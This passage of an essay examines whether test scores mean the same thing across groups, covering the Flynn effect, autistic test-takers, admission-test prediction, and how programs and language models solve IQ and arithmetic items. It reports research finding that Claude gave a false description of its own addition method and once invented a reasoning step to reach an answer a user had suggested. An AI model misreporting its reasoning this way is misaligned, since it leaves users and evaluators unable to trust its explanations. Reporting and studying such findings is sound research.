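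Changes in item difficulty can also hide whether ability has changed. When a recent sample of French adults did worse on a Wechsler test from 1999, two researchers attributed the apparent decline in intelligence to biological causes. Gonthier, Grégoire and Besançon (2021), in *No negative Flynn effect in France*, found that scores had fallen only on five subtests that depend heavily on cultural knowledge. About a quarter of the items on those subtests had become harder for recent test-takers than for earlier ones of equal ability. The more a subtest depended on culture, the more its scores had fallen (a correlation of 0.95).

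Invariance sometimes holds over time. Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues (2024), in *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)*, report a decline in figural reasoning that passed the invariance check. In that case it is reasonable to say that the ability itself declined, at least judging by item statistics.

### How later generations solved the puzzles

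Wicherts and colleagues could show that the scores had changed their meaning, but not what people were doing differently. Fox and Mitchum (2013), in *A Knowledge-Based Theory of Rising Scores on “Culture-Free” Tests*, proposed an answer for Raven's Progressive Matrices, the test with the largest Flynn effect. Each problem is an array of figures with one missing, and the test-taker has to work out the rules behind the array and choose the figure that completes it. In an easy problem the number of dots might go from one to three across each row. The hardest problems have rules that nobody can read off the figures themselves. Fox and Mitchum give a version with symbols:

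&$B is to B&$ as T&T is to $$_

The missing symbol is &, because every symbol in each half of the analogy has to appear twice. The rule is simple, but nothing about & suggests that it is half of a pair, so the solver has to stop looking at what the symbols are and try out roles they might play. Fox and Mitchum think that people born later are more used to doing this.

One study compared people born around 1940 with people born around 1990. The earlier group was less able to match figures that shared only an abstract role. But among people with the same score, those born earlier had worked out more of the rules than those born later. Two people with 40 right answers had therefore not necessarily done the same amount of reasoning.

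The groups in this study also differed in age, and reasoning declines with age. In *Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores* (2014), the same researchers used data from Long Beach, California, to compare 511 people born between 1899 and 1920 with 723 born between 1921 and 1940, all aged 58 to 79 when tested. They completed letter series such as aybycydy_, where the repeated y makes the pattern easy to see, and abbacddceff_, where the letters must be grouped by position. The answer to both is e. Fox and Mitchum sorted the items by how abstract a match they required before comparing the cohorts. The later cohort scored about 6 IQ points higher overall. Its members also did better on the abstract component than members of the earlier cohort with the same general level of ability.

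Fox and Mitchum conclude that the best evidence that two people with equal scores are psychologically alike comes from modelling how they choose their answers. This supports the argument from mechanisms, but their method weakens one of its premises, because they found a difference in process between the cohorts using only behaviour. They started with a theory of what each item requires and tested it on patterns of right and wrong answers, which revealed a difference that total scores had hidden. The inference is indirect, however. Items that require more abstraction may also put more load on working memory, and Fox and Mitchum rejected working memory as the explanation partly on theoretical grounds.

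### Two tests, two pictures of autism

Psychologists often use Raven's matrices and the Wechsler scales for the same purpose, because most people do about equally well on both. Raven's is a booklet of 60 picture problems that requires very little language. A Wechsler test has varied subtests, and in many of them an examiner asks questions aloud, such as what a word means or what to do in an everyday situation. Autism often affects how people communicate, so the choice of test might matter for autistic people in a way that it doesn't for others.

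Michelle Dawson and colleagues (2007) gave both tests to 38 autistic children for *The Level and Nature of Autistic Intelligence*. On average, the children scored at the 26th percentile on the Wechsler scale and the 56th on Raven's. For some, the gap was more than 70 percentile points. About a third of the children scored in the range of intellectual disability on the Wechsler scale, but only 5% scored that low on Raven's. Non-autistic children showed no such gap, and the researchers found a similar contrast between small samples of autistic and non-autistic adults. They concluded that psychologists had been underestimating the intelligence of autistic people.

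The average gap looks larger in percentiles than on the IQ scale. The 26th percentile corresponds to an IQ of about 90 and the 56th to about 102, a difference of around 12 points. That is still enough to change which school a child goes to. Out-of-date norms can't explain the gap, because the non-autistic children's scores came from the same norms.

*The Level and Nature of Autistic Intelligence Revisited*, by Sven Bölte, Isabel Dziobek and Fritz Poustka (2009), reports a much smaller gap between autistic people's Raven's and Wechsler scores than Dawson's study did. Bölte and his colleagues tested 48 autistic people, 28 people with other diagnoses and 25 people with none. Only the autistic group did better on Raven's than on the Wechsler scales, and the difference appeared only among those whose Wechsler IQ was below 85. The researchers recommended the Wechsler scales as the first choice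 for autistic people with higher IQs.

Even the gap among people who scored below 85 could be partly due to chance. If two tests correlate 0.7 in the general population, people who score 70 on one will average about 79 on the other (100 − 0.7 × 30), because a very low score is partly bad luck.

In *Does WISC-IV Underestimate the Intelligence of Autistic Children?*, Anne-Marie Nader and colleagues (2016), from the Montreal group to which Dawson belonged, repeated the comparison with a newer Wechsler test. They tested 25 autistic and 22 typically developing children. The autistic children again did better on Raven's than on the full Wechsler scale, but the other children didn't. Within the Wechsler test, the autistic children were strongest on perceptual reasoning and weaker on verbal comprehension, working memory and processing speed. This narrows the dispute to the full-scale IQ, which averages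 these abilities and so describes a child with a very uneven profile badly.

Together, the studies make it likely that the full Wechsler score underestimates the reasoning of some autistic people, especially those with low scores. They don't support adding 30 percentile points to every autistic person's result. A gap between two tests also doesn't show by itself which one is wrong. Raven's scores might be too high for people who are unusually good at seeing patterns, or Wechsler scores might be too low for people who find it hard to talk to an examiner.

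### Matrix problems in a brain scanner

In *Enhanced Visual Processing Contributes to Matrix Reasoning in Autism* (2009), Isabelle Soulières and colleagues studied how autistic people solve matrix problems. They scanned 15 autistic and 18 non-autistic people with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. The groups were alike in age, sex, handedness and Wechsler IQ. Each person solved the 60 Raven's problems at their own pace, along with 60 problems that looked similar but only required matching a pattern.

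On the matching problems, the groups didn't differ in accuracy, speed or brain activity. On the Raven's problems they were about equally accurate, but the autistic participants were faster. They also had more activity in visual areas at the back of the brain and less in parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex usually involved in reasoning. The difference in activity remained when the researchers compared only participants who had done equally well on Raven's.

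The autistic participants solved the problems faster than non-autistic people with the same Wechsler IQ, but the study found no clear difference in accuracy. If autistic people in general did much better on Raven's than their Wechsler IQ suggests, this group should have got more problems right. With so few participants, a modest difference in accuracy could easily have gone unnoticed, but the result fits Bölte's smaller gap better than Dawson's large one.

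The scans are also limited evidence about mechanism, because they show where brain activity changed but not which steps a person took. The autistic participants may have found the rules by a more visual method, or they may have taken the same steps as everyone else and done the visual ones more thoroughly. Soulières and her colleagues say only that visual processing may play a larger part in autistic reasoning.

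Even if the method really was different, it would be strange to dismiss the autistic participants' scores for that reason. They solved problems that require people to work out rules, including hard ones, as accurately as the comparison group. A visual method that finds the rule is a way of reasoning, unlike a stored list of answers. The study doesn't show whether an autistic person's Raven's score predicts the same things as anyone else's, such as how well they will do at university. The researchers would have had to follow people outside the scanner to find out.

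### Is a human brain enough?

Everyone in these studies had a human brain, but some of their scores weren't comparable. This counts against the idea that being made of the same parts is enough. It doesn't refute the view that test-takers must take the same steps, because on Fox and Mitchum's account the later generations had learned to take different ones. The French data fit that view less well. People presumably remember a fact about a famous writer in much the same way in any decade, but the items became harder because fewer people had come across the facts. So two people who use the same method may have scores that aren't comparable, if one has had less chance to learn what the items require.

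A sceptic about AI scores can accept all this and reply that people differ far less from each other than they do from machines. Autistic and non-autistic people grow up with bodies, learn to talk from other people and have similar limits on memory. If one group relies more on vision to solve a puzzle, that is a small variation within a common design, and we can learn little from it about whether to trust the score of a system with a completely different one. The Flynn effect even seems to support the sceptic. If being born twenty years apart can change what a score means, a language model's score should be much further from meaning what a person's does.

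The reply is strong against anyone who argues directly from autistic people to machines, but it is a weaker reason to reject every comparison, because the overall size of a difference doesn't determine how much it affects a particular test. The two Long Beach cohorts were alike in almost every respect, but they differed in the kind of abstraction that the letter puzzles required. Conversely, a machine could be unlike us in most ways and still have the ability that some test measures. To find out, testers would need the kind of detailed comparison that Fox and Mitchum made. Fox and Mitchum had answers from hundreds of people in each cohort, whereas a new language model is often a single test-taker.

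## Admission tests that predict differently for different groups

Universities use admission tests to predict how well applicants will do in their courses. Grades arrive within a year, so researchers can check whether the same score predicts the same grades for men and women, or for students from different ethnic groups. Often it doesn't. A test can measure two groups in exactly the same way and still predict different grades for them, so a difference in prediction doesn't prove that the test measures the groups differently.

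### Two regression lines

The usual check comes from Cleary (1968), in *Test Bias*, a comparison of Black and white students at racially integrated colleges. Researchers collect test scores and later grades, and fit a straight line in each group:

predicted grade = intercept + slope × test score

The slope is how much the predicted grade rises with each extra point on the test. The gap between the groups' predicted grades changes with the score if the slopes differ, and is the same at every score if only the intercepts differ. By Cleary's definition, the test is unbiased if both groups have the same line.

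If the lines that predict grades for two groups have different intercepts, a university that uses one line for everybody will predict grades that are too low for one group (underprediction) and too high for the other (overprediction). Psychologists call such differences between groups differential prediction.

### Women's grades

Women earn higher college grades than admission tests predict. In *Sex-specific differential prediction of college admission tests*, Fischer, Schult and Hell (2013) combined 130 samples totaling 493,048 students. Women's grades were 0.14 standard deviations better than predicted, and men's were 0.16 worse. On a four-point scale, women's grades were 0.24 points higher than those of men with the same test result, a little less than the step from a B to a B plus. The difference appeared in both older and more recent studies. *High-Stakes Testing Case Study* (Culpepper,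 Aguinis and colleagues, 2019) cites later research that also found it.

MinnPost (2016) reports that some people think women get better grades because they choose easier courses. Others think women are more conscientious, which helps more over months of coursework than in an exam that lasts a few hours. *Once Upon a Time in the Test*, a dissertation on sex differences in prediction, suggests that women also approach academic work more holistically, which lowers their test scores but helps them in their courses.

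Some direct evidence supports the explanation from conscientiousness. In *Fairness von Studierfähigkeitstests*, Fischer (2013) followed a large group of first-year students who had taken one of two German admission tests. The tests underpredicted women's grades by about as much as in the meta-analysis. The underprediction shrank but didn't disappear when self-discipline or achievement motivation was taken into account. Adding school grades to the test score also reduces it, presumably because school grades partly reflect the same habits. Tests for graduate programmes underpredict women's grades less than undergraduate tests do, and Fischer thinks this is because the men and women who continue to graduate study have more similar personalities.

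If this explanation is right, the tests may measure reasoning equally well in men and women, and the predictions are wrong because grades also depend on something the tests don't measure. Fischer found the largest underprediction among high performers, so women lose most at selective universities.

### Equal measurement, unequal prediction

Even if grades depended only on luck and the ability the test measures, predictions could still differ between groups. The psychometrician Roger Millsap proved this in 1997, and *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* (Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts, 2008) builds on his result.

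The proof uses the measurement model from the driving test, with one ability behind both the score and the later grade:

score = test intercept + test loading × ability + error

grade = grade intercept + grade loading × ability + error

The intercepts, loadings and error variances are the same in both groups. Two equally able students therefore have the same expected score and the same expected grade, whichever group they belong to. (The test intercept here is not the intercept of Cleary's line.)

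An admissions officer who knew each applicant's ability could ignore the groups. But the officer knows only the score, which is partly luck, and has to estimate the ability from it. How far to trust the score depends on its reliability, the share of the variation in a group's scores that comes from ability:

reliability = (loading² × ability variance) / (loading² × ability variance + error variance)

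If the reliability is 1, the score gives the ability exactly. If it is 0, the score is pure luck and the best estimate for everyone is the group's average. Between these extremes, the best estimate is a weighted mixture of the two, as Sočan (2026) derives in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*:

expected ability = (1 − reliability) × group mean + (reliability ÷ test loading) × (score − test intercept)

Putting this estimate into the equation for grades gives Millsap's result:

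predicted grade = grade intercept + grade loading × [(1 − reliability) × group mean + (reliability ÷ test loading) × (score − test intercept)]

The prediction depends on the group's average ability, even though the test treats both groups identically. For example, let both loadings be 1, both intercepts 0 and the reliability 0.8. Average ability is 0 in group A and 1 in group B. For a student with a score of 1, the predicted grades are:

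- in group A, 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8
- in group B, 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.0

In group A, a score of 1 is above average. More students have abilities just below 1 than just above it, so a score of 1 is more often due to good luck than to bad. In group B, 1 is the average, and good and bad luck balance out. The gap of 0.2 is the same at every score, so a single prediction line for both groups would underpredict B's grades and overpredict A's.

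A tester could make the two lines identical only by distorting the test's scores. If the tester added 0.25 points to every score in group B, B's prediction would become 0.2 + 0.8 × (score − 0.25), which equals A's prediction of 0.8 × score. The test would then pass Cleary's check because members of B scored higher than equally able members of A. Borsboom and colleagues consider this a good reason to define bias by measurement rather than prediction.

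Millsap's result can't explain every case of differential prediction. Olivera Aguilar (2010), whose thesis *A Study of Statistical Power and Type I Errors* Millsap supervised, points out that the model fails when one group has the higher average test score and the other has the higher average grade. If a single ability determined both, the same group would average higher on both. So where men do better on an admission test and women get better grades, either the test measures them differently or grades also depend on something else, such as self-discipline.

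### Groups with less spread

Groups can also differ in how much their members' abilities vary. In group A, the ability variance is 1 and the error variance is 0.25, so the reliability is 1 / 1.25 = 0.8. Suppose group C has the same average ability as A but half the standard deviation, so its ability variance is 0.25. The same test, with the same error variance, has a reliability of only 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5 in group C. Since the slope of the line depends on the reliability, C's line is flatter.

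| Group | Average ability | Standard deviation of ability | Reliability | Predicted grade at score 0 | At score 1 | At score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Abilities near 2 are very rare in group C, so a student from C who scores 2 has probably been lucky. Borsboom and colleagues think something similar happens in American admissions. The SAT's reliability is typically above 0.8 in the general population. But students know roughly what scores a university expects, so applicants to the same university tend to have similar abilities. The test's reliability among them may be much lower.

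Under this model, a test can both measure and predict in exactly the same way for two groups only if the groups have the same average and spread of ability, or if the scores contain no error. The conflict between these two properties may still be too small to matter. For example, if the groups' averages differ by half a standard deviation and the reliability is 0.7 in both, the expected abilities of two people with the same score, one from each group, differ by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 standard deviations. Sočan tentatively treats differences below 0.2 as negligible.

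### Opposite verdicts on the same test

In the United States, admission tests tend to overpredict the grades of ethnic minority students, and some researchers conclude that the tests are biased in these students' favour. Borsboom and colleagues reply that the same data can support the opposite conclusion if one predicts test scores from grades instead. If grades in the example above are as error-prone as test scores, students with a grade of 1 will average 0.8 on the test in group A and 1.0 in group B. The test, which in fact treats both groups alike, now seems biased against A, whereas Cleary's check suggested that it favoured A.

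Culpepper and colleagues examined measurement and prediction together, using data on students who entered 176 American colleges between 2006 and 2008. They modelled school grades and three SAT subtests as depending on a common factor. On the mathematics subtest, Black students scored on average nearly a third of a standard deviation lower than white students with the same level of the factor. So a test may overpredict a group's grades while part of it underestimates the group's ability. The estimate assumes that at least one of the measures works the same way in both groups, which the data can't fully confirm.

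They also found that nearly a quarter of the statistically significant differences in prediction intercepts were no longer significant once they allowed for errors in the test scores. Millsap's result would lead one to expect this if measurement error causes some of the overprediction. But correcting for error also tends to make estimates less precise, so some differences might have lost significance for that reason alone. Borsboom and colleagues caution that the groups may not differ in ability at all, in which case overprediction must have other causes.

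In *Inferential conditions in the statistical detection of measurement bias*, Millsap and Meredith (1992) concluded that studies that use only observed scores and outcomes can't in general show whether a test is biased. Researchers also need a model of how the scores depend on ability.

### Who gets in

Borsboom and colleagues found a further conflict that arises when universities use a pass mark to decide whom to admit. Most people want a test to give equally able applicants the same chance regardless of group, and to make mistakes equally often in each group. When groups differ in average ability, a test that meets the first requirement usually fails the second.

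In their example, everyone with an ability above 0 is suitable, and the university accepts everyone who scores above 0. Test errors have a standard deviation of 1, so an applicant with an ability of 1 has a 16% chance of scoring too low, and one with an ability of 2 has a 2% chance. These chances are the same in both groups. But in the lower-scoring group, 80% of applicants have an ability of 1 and 20% have an ability of 2, while in the other group the shares are reversed. The university therefore wrongly rejects 13% of the lower-scoring group (0.8 × 16% + 0.2 × 2%) and 5% of the other. More of the lower-scoring group's suitable applicants are close to the pass mark, where a small error can make them fail.

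Borsboom and colleagues also simulated two groups whose average abilities were one standard deviation apart. The share of suitable applicants who got in was 5 to 10 percentage points lower in the lower-scoring group. With less reliable tests, the share of admitted applicants who were suitable differed between the groups by as much as 20 points.

*Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited* (Heesen and Romeijn, 2022) corrected the original paper's treatment of groups with different spreads and showed that the conflict doesn't require normally distributed abilities or a linear relation between ability and score. Separate pass marks could even out some of the errors between groups, but equally able applicants from different groups would then have different chances of passing. Borsboom and colleagues would rather make tests more reliable near the pass mark, where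 most mistakes happen.

### When the other group is a set of AI systems

AI systems may differ from people much more than one group of students differs from another. Suppose an exam measures people and language models in exactly the same way, though no one has shown that any exam does. Suppose also that people's abilities have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while the latest models have an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.25. If the error variance is again 0.25, the reliability is 0.8 for people but only 0.0625 / 0.3125 = 0.2 for the models.

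A person who scores 2 has a predicted outcome of 1.6, while a model with the same score has a predicted outcome of 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.8. Adding a fixed bonus to the models' predictions wouldn't solve the problem, because the two prediction lines cross at a score of 4, and above that the prediction is higher for the person.

Since it isn't clear what the population of language models is, one could also compare the model with everything on a public leaderboard, including many old and weak systems. If abilities on the leaderboard have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, the reliability is 4 / 4.25 = 0.94, and the prediction for a model that scores 2 falls from 2.8 to about 1.9, even though the model and its answers are the same.

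Testers can reduce this problem by using many more questions. With 25 times as many, the error variance of the average score would fall from 0.25 to 0.01 if the errors on different questions were independent. The predictions at a score of 2 would then be about 1.98 for a person and 2.14 for one of the latest models. A model can take an exam that long, though few people would. The added questions have to be new, because repeating the old ones would average out only the randomness in the model's choice of words.

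Adding questions to an exam doesn't help when the outcome depends on something the exam doesn't measure. If women get better grades than predicted because they are more self-disciplined, even a perfectly reliable reasoning test would underpredict their grades. A model may likewise be much more or less persistent than people with the same score.

This limits what the invariance check proposed by Sühr and colleagues could establish. Even if a test passed this check for people and models, the rule that links people's scores to their later performance might not apply to models. And if a single line predicted equally well for two groups with such different averages, that would be a reason to suspect that the test measured them differently, at least if one ability underlay both the scores and the outcomes.

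An employer could instead fit a line to models' own scores and results, but would have to refit it often because each new generation of models can change the average and spread that the line depends on.

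## Two machines that reached right answers by unhuman methods

Fox and Mitchum had to use patterns of right and wrong answers to infer how people solve puzzles. Machines can be easier to study, because researchers can read a program's code, or alter part of a neural network and see how its answers change. They have done so with a short program that took IQ tests and with language models that add numbers.

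### An average IQ from 960 lines of code

*A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a program of about 960 lines of Perl. It first looks for keywords. If a question contains "what", "which" or "insert", a word such as "series" or "number", and a row of digits, the program treats it as a number series and checks the row against a short list of patterns. In 7, 10, 13, 16 the difference is always 3, so the answer is 19. In 3, 6, 12, 24 each number is double the last, so the answer is 48. Other rules cover squares, cubes and Fibonacci series, in which each number is the sum of the previous two.

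The program also handled some word puzzles, such as finding two letters that complete *ma*, *fa* and *chara*. It tried endings from a stored word list until one fitted all three (*de*, for made, fade and charade).

The program could do little else. Sanghi and Dowe had ideas for handling matrices, directions, comparisons, codes and odd-one-out questions, but hadn't implemented them. When they couldn't enter a multiple-choice question into the program, as with pictures, they gave it the average mark for guessing, such as a quarter of a mark for four options. They retyped most of the other questions in a form it could read.

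| Test | Program's IQ | Human average given |
|---|---|---|
| A.C.E. | 108 | 100 |
| Eysenck, tests 1 to 8 | 107.5, 107.5, 101, 103.25, 107.5, 95, 112.5, 110 | 90–110 |
| I.Q. Test Labs | 59 | 80–120 |
| Testedich.de | 84 | 100 |
| Test from Norway | 60 | 100 |

The average of the twelve scores is 96.27, but the psychologist Hans Eysenck wrote eight of the tests. If each of the five sources counts once, the average falls to about 83. The program did well on tests with a lot of mathematics and pattern-finding, and badly on those that required general knowledge or an understanding of language.

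Sanghi and Dowe mention that some readers might call the program intelligent. They also offer another explanation, that IQ tests are easy to automate because giving one takes little more than a list of questions with known answers. The code makes this explanation much more plausible. A person who scores 108 can usually also follow directions to a shop and work out who is tallest from a few comparisons. The program had no rules for either task, and a small change in a question's wording could make it fail.

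### A challenge to Watson

In 2011 IBM's program Watson won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Douglas Detterman, who edited the journal *Intelligence*, responded with a challenge. He and his colleagues would write a new set of intelligence tests for Watson and give it "an actual IQ score". Programmers would know the types of question in advance at the first level of the challenge but not at the second, and only a computer that passed the second level could count as truly intelligent. Detterman doubted that anyone would accept the challenge soon.

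Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied that a student project had already come close in 2003, after a quarter of a semester's work. The Perl program also passed tests it hadn't seen before, though their questions were of familiar types. Its purpose was to show that ordinary IQ tests don't suit machines.

They agreed that Detterman's colleagues could write a test that average people would pass and the program would fail. But programmers would then add more rules, and the testers would have to find new questions. Websites that used CAPTCHAs, the distorted-letter puzzles meant to keep out automated programs, were already in this kind of race. Questions chosen because current machines fail them distinguish people from those machines, but that doesn't make them a good measure of intelligence.

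Dowe and Hernández-Orallo also doubted that testers could use human data to choose better questions. Psychologists often prefer tests with a high loading on *g*, the general factor they infer because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Completing a series has a high loading on *g* in people, yet it was one of the few things the program did well. Reading distorted letters presumably has a low loading, and computers of the time struggled with it. A loading reflects which abilities go together in people, but a programmer can build one ability without the others.

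Hernández-Orallo had earlier tried to define the difficulty of a series without human data. His C-test rates a series by the length of the shortest program that generates it. People's C-test scores correlated strongly with their IQ scores. But the Perl program did slightly better than people, so a mathematical definition of difficulty didn't prevent a narrow program from scoring well either.

### Adding by rotation

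In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three language models that nobody had given rules for arithmetic. They asked each model for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%.

Inside a language model, each number it reads becomes a long list of values (4,096 of them in GPT-J). Kantamneni and Tegmark found that they could reconstruct much of what matters for addition from nine quantities. One is the number itself. The other eight are the cosine and sine of its position on four circles, where a full turn takes 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps:

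helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)], for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The matrix C turns the nine quantities back into the model's list of values. As the number increases, the point moves around each circle and along a straight line at the same time, tracing a helix, the shape of a coiled spring.

To add two numbers this way, the model has to combine their rotations on each circle. For 36 + 59, the angles are:

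| Steps in a full turn | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Combined angle | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The other circles help because neighbouring numbers on the largest one are only 3.6° apart, so a slightly inaccurate reading could give 93 or 97 instead of 95. On the circle with ten steps, neighbours are 36° apart, so the model can still identify the last digit as 5. The straight-line part distinguishes 95 from 195, which share the same position on every circle.

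The model has cosines and sines, so it can't simply add the angles. It could use the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. For the largest circle this gives (−0.637 × −0.844) − (0.771 × −0.536) = 0.951, the cosine of 342°. Kantamneni and Tegmark know what goes into this step and what comes out, and they suspect that models do something like this in between, but they couldn't find the calculation.

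To test whether GPT-J relies on the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark recorded its activity at the first number of a sum, then gave it a sum with a different first number and inserted the recording. This raised the model's internal score for the answer to the first sum by 8.34 points. A reconstruction of the recording from the nine quantities raised it by 7.21, while one from an ordinary polynomial with as many terms raised it by 3.09. Removing the helix from the model's activity harmed addition about as much as removing all activity at that position. These results are good evidence that GPT-J uses the helix to add. The evidence is weaker for Llama, which Kantamneni and Tegmark think may also use other methods.

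Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) then found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama uses the same mechanism to calculate with months, weekdays and hours. Asked which month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8, gets 14 and converts this to February. When the researchers copied the internal result of 6 + 8 into an unrelated question about months, Llama tended to answer February. They also identified 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one layer, that carry out much of this calculation. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the others in that layer reduced it only to 86%.

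Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a less technical account of this work, suggests that a model would reuse one method because training has to fit many skills into a limited number of parameters, and so favours mechanisms that serve several of them. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), further training of the same model made its existing circles sharper.

### What Claude wrote about its own arithmetic

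In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two routes that run in parallel. One estimates the sum, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get something near 92. The other works out only the last digit, using the memorised fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

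This resembles the rotations in GPT-J, where the small circles determine the last digit and the large one gives the approximate size. But the researchers used different tools on different models, and nobody has shown that the mechanisms are the same.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it said it had used the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. But they found that Claude had used the same two routes to produce the 95 in this conversation, with no sign of the school method. They think the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, and learned to add by a separate process.

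This matters for testing because examiners often ask candidates to show their working. Claude's false description of its method would have earned full marks for working. People can also be wrong about their own methods, but a pupil who describes carrying the 1 has usually carried it.

Claude gave its answer before it described the method. When a model writes out its steps first, they can become part of how it reaches the answer. The researchers found one case in which Claude's written steps for an easy square root matched its internal computation. In another, a user suggested an answer to a cosine problem that Claude couldn't solve, and Claude worked backwards from the suggestion to invent a step that led to it. Written steps are therefore sometimes good evidence of a model's method, but a tester can't tell from the text alone when they are.

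### Where the errors fell

If knowing a mechanism helps predict performance on untested problems, it should also help predict errors. Of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were exactly 10 too low and 27.9% were exactly 10 too high. A teacher would recognise the first kind of error, which a child makes by forgetting to carry the 1 in 36 + 59 and writing 85.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J was also failing to carry. If it were, answers that were 10 too low should have been especially common when the last digits added up to 10 or more, but they weren't. The fault seems to lie in how the model turns the finished helix into an answer. Its scores for possible answers rise and fall with a period of ten, so numbers 10 away from the correct one also score highly. The scores also tend to be higher for smaller numbers, which would explain why answers are more often 10 too low than 10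 too high. The circles make this account plausible, but the researchers worked it out after seeing the errors.

A later study went further with longer sums. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, gave the model Qwen3-4B 10,000 problems, each with three ten-digit numbers to add. In the school method, a column either passes on a carry or doesn't. Wen and colleagues propose that the model instead estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential, from the columns to the right, and rounds it down:

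Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

estimated carry = Φ + ε, rounded down

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ is the sum in the column after that, and ε is random noise inside the model. If r₁ is 9, r₂ is 8 and there are no further columns, Φ is 0.98 and the correct carry is 0. Wen and colleagues estimate that the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.05. Noise of that size would push the total above 1 about 34% of the time, and the model would wrongly carry a 1. At Φ = 0.5 this would almost never happen.

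The errors followed this pattern closely, peaking where Φ was near a whole number (R² = 0.80). Wen and colleagues fitted the amount of noise to the same errors, so the result supports the shape of the curve more than its height. They also corrected some of the model's answers using its internal activity, which raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6%. When they supplied the true carry as well, a similar correction reached 96.0%.

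Someone who adds column by column has no reason to find 0.98 harder than 0.5, because the carry is 0 in both cases. So this mechanism helps identify difficult sums that a tester who thinks only of the school method would miss.

The pattern doesn't apply to all arithmetic. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested small models on 16,991 multiplication problems and found that their errors didn't fit it. In small Qwen models, wrong digits towards the right of the answer were mostly still odd where the correct digit was odd, and even where it was even.

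Researchers can also learn a lot about a model's errors without looking inside it. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) found that leading models became less accurate at addition as the numbers got longer. Two kinds of mistake, misaligned digits and failed carries, explained 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The failed carries looked mostly like independent random errors. If each carry failed 1% of the time, a model would get about 90% of sums with ten carries right (0.99¹⁰), but only 37% of sums with a hundred (0.99¹⁰⁰). A high score on short sums would then be a poor guide to accuracy on long ones, even though the method is the same.

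### How far each method reaches

The Perl program failed to count as intelligent even though its way of continuing a series is fairly human. Someone who has practised for an IQ test also checks whether the differences are equal, then whether each number is a multiple of the last. Adding by rotation is much stranger, yet a language model that does it has a better claim to be able to add than the Perl program has to be able to reason. Similarity to people on the tested items therefore doesn't explain why one claim is better than the other.

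Millière and Rathkopf, who warn against mechanistic chauvinism, would say that generality separates them. This is closer to the truth, but the Perl program has some generality. Unlike Block's machine, it doesn't need a stored reply to each question, so it can continue 7, 10, 13, 16 or an arithmetic series that nobody has ever written down. If the claim were only that the program can continue arithmetic series, it would deserve to pass.

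The addition methods have limits too. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J seems to represent three-digit numbers differently from smaller ones, so success with two digits doesn't guarantee success with three. Llama can usually name the month six months after August, but Feucht and colleagues found that it couldn't do the same kind of arithmetic when asked for remainders after division by 12. When it got a question about months wrong, it had often computed the right sum and then converted it to the wrong month, so a tester who knew only about the addition step would have overestimated how well it would do on these questions.

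Still, Claude uses its addition machinery for more than questions with a plus sign. The Anthropic researchers found that the part that combines a final 6 with a final 9 also helps Claude to date journal articles. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, for example, appeared in 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the first volume. When the researchers replaced this part with one for 9 and 9, Claude changed the year to 1998. An addition test would be unlikely to include journal citations, so its score wouldn't have revealed this connection.

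How much generality a machine needs depends on what someone wants to conclude from its score. A tester can conclude that GPT-J adds most pairs of two-digit numbers without knowing how it does so, because all 10,000 sums can be checked. An IQ test has only a few dozen questions, but its score is used to judge reasoning of every kind. People who have the abilities those questions test usually have other abilities too, but the Perl program didn't. Its scores of 59 and 60 on two of the other tests were a warning of this, even to someone who had never read the code.

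## Personality questionnaires given to language models

A personality questionnaire presents statements such as "I worry about things", and test-takers rate how well each one describes them, often from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Unlike arithmetic problems, these items have no right answers. Many questionnaires measure the Big Five traits, which are openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

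Language models will fill in these questionnaires too. In *AI Psychometrics*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues gave several of them to early models and found, among other things, that the models' answers stressed moral norms usually associated with conservative politics. The title of idw's 2024 press release about the study, *Study Shows that Language-Based AI Models Have Hidden Morals and Values*, presents such scores as discoveries about the models. Other researchers reported that GPT models were more psychopathic and narcissistic than the average person.

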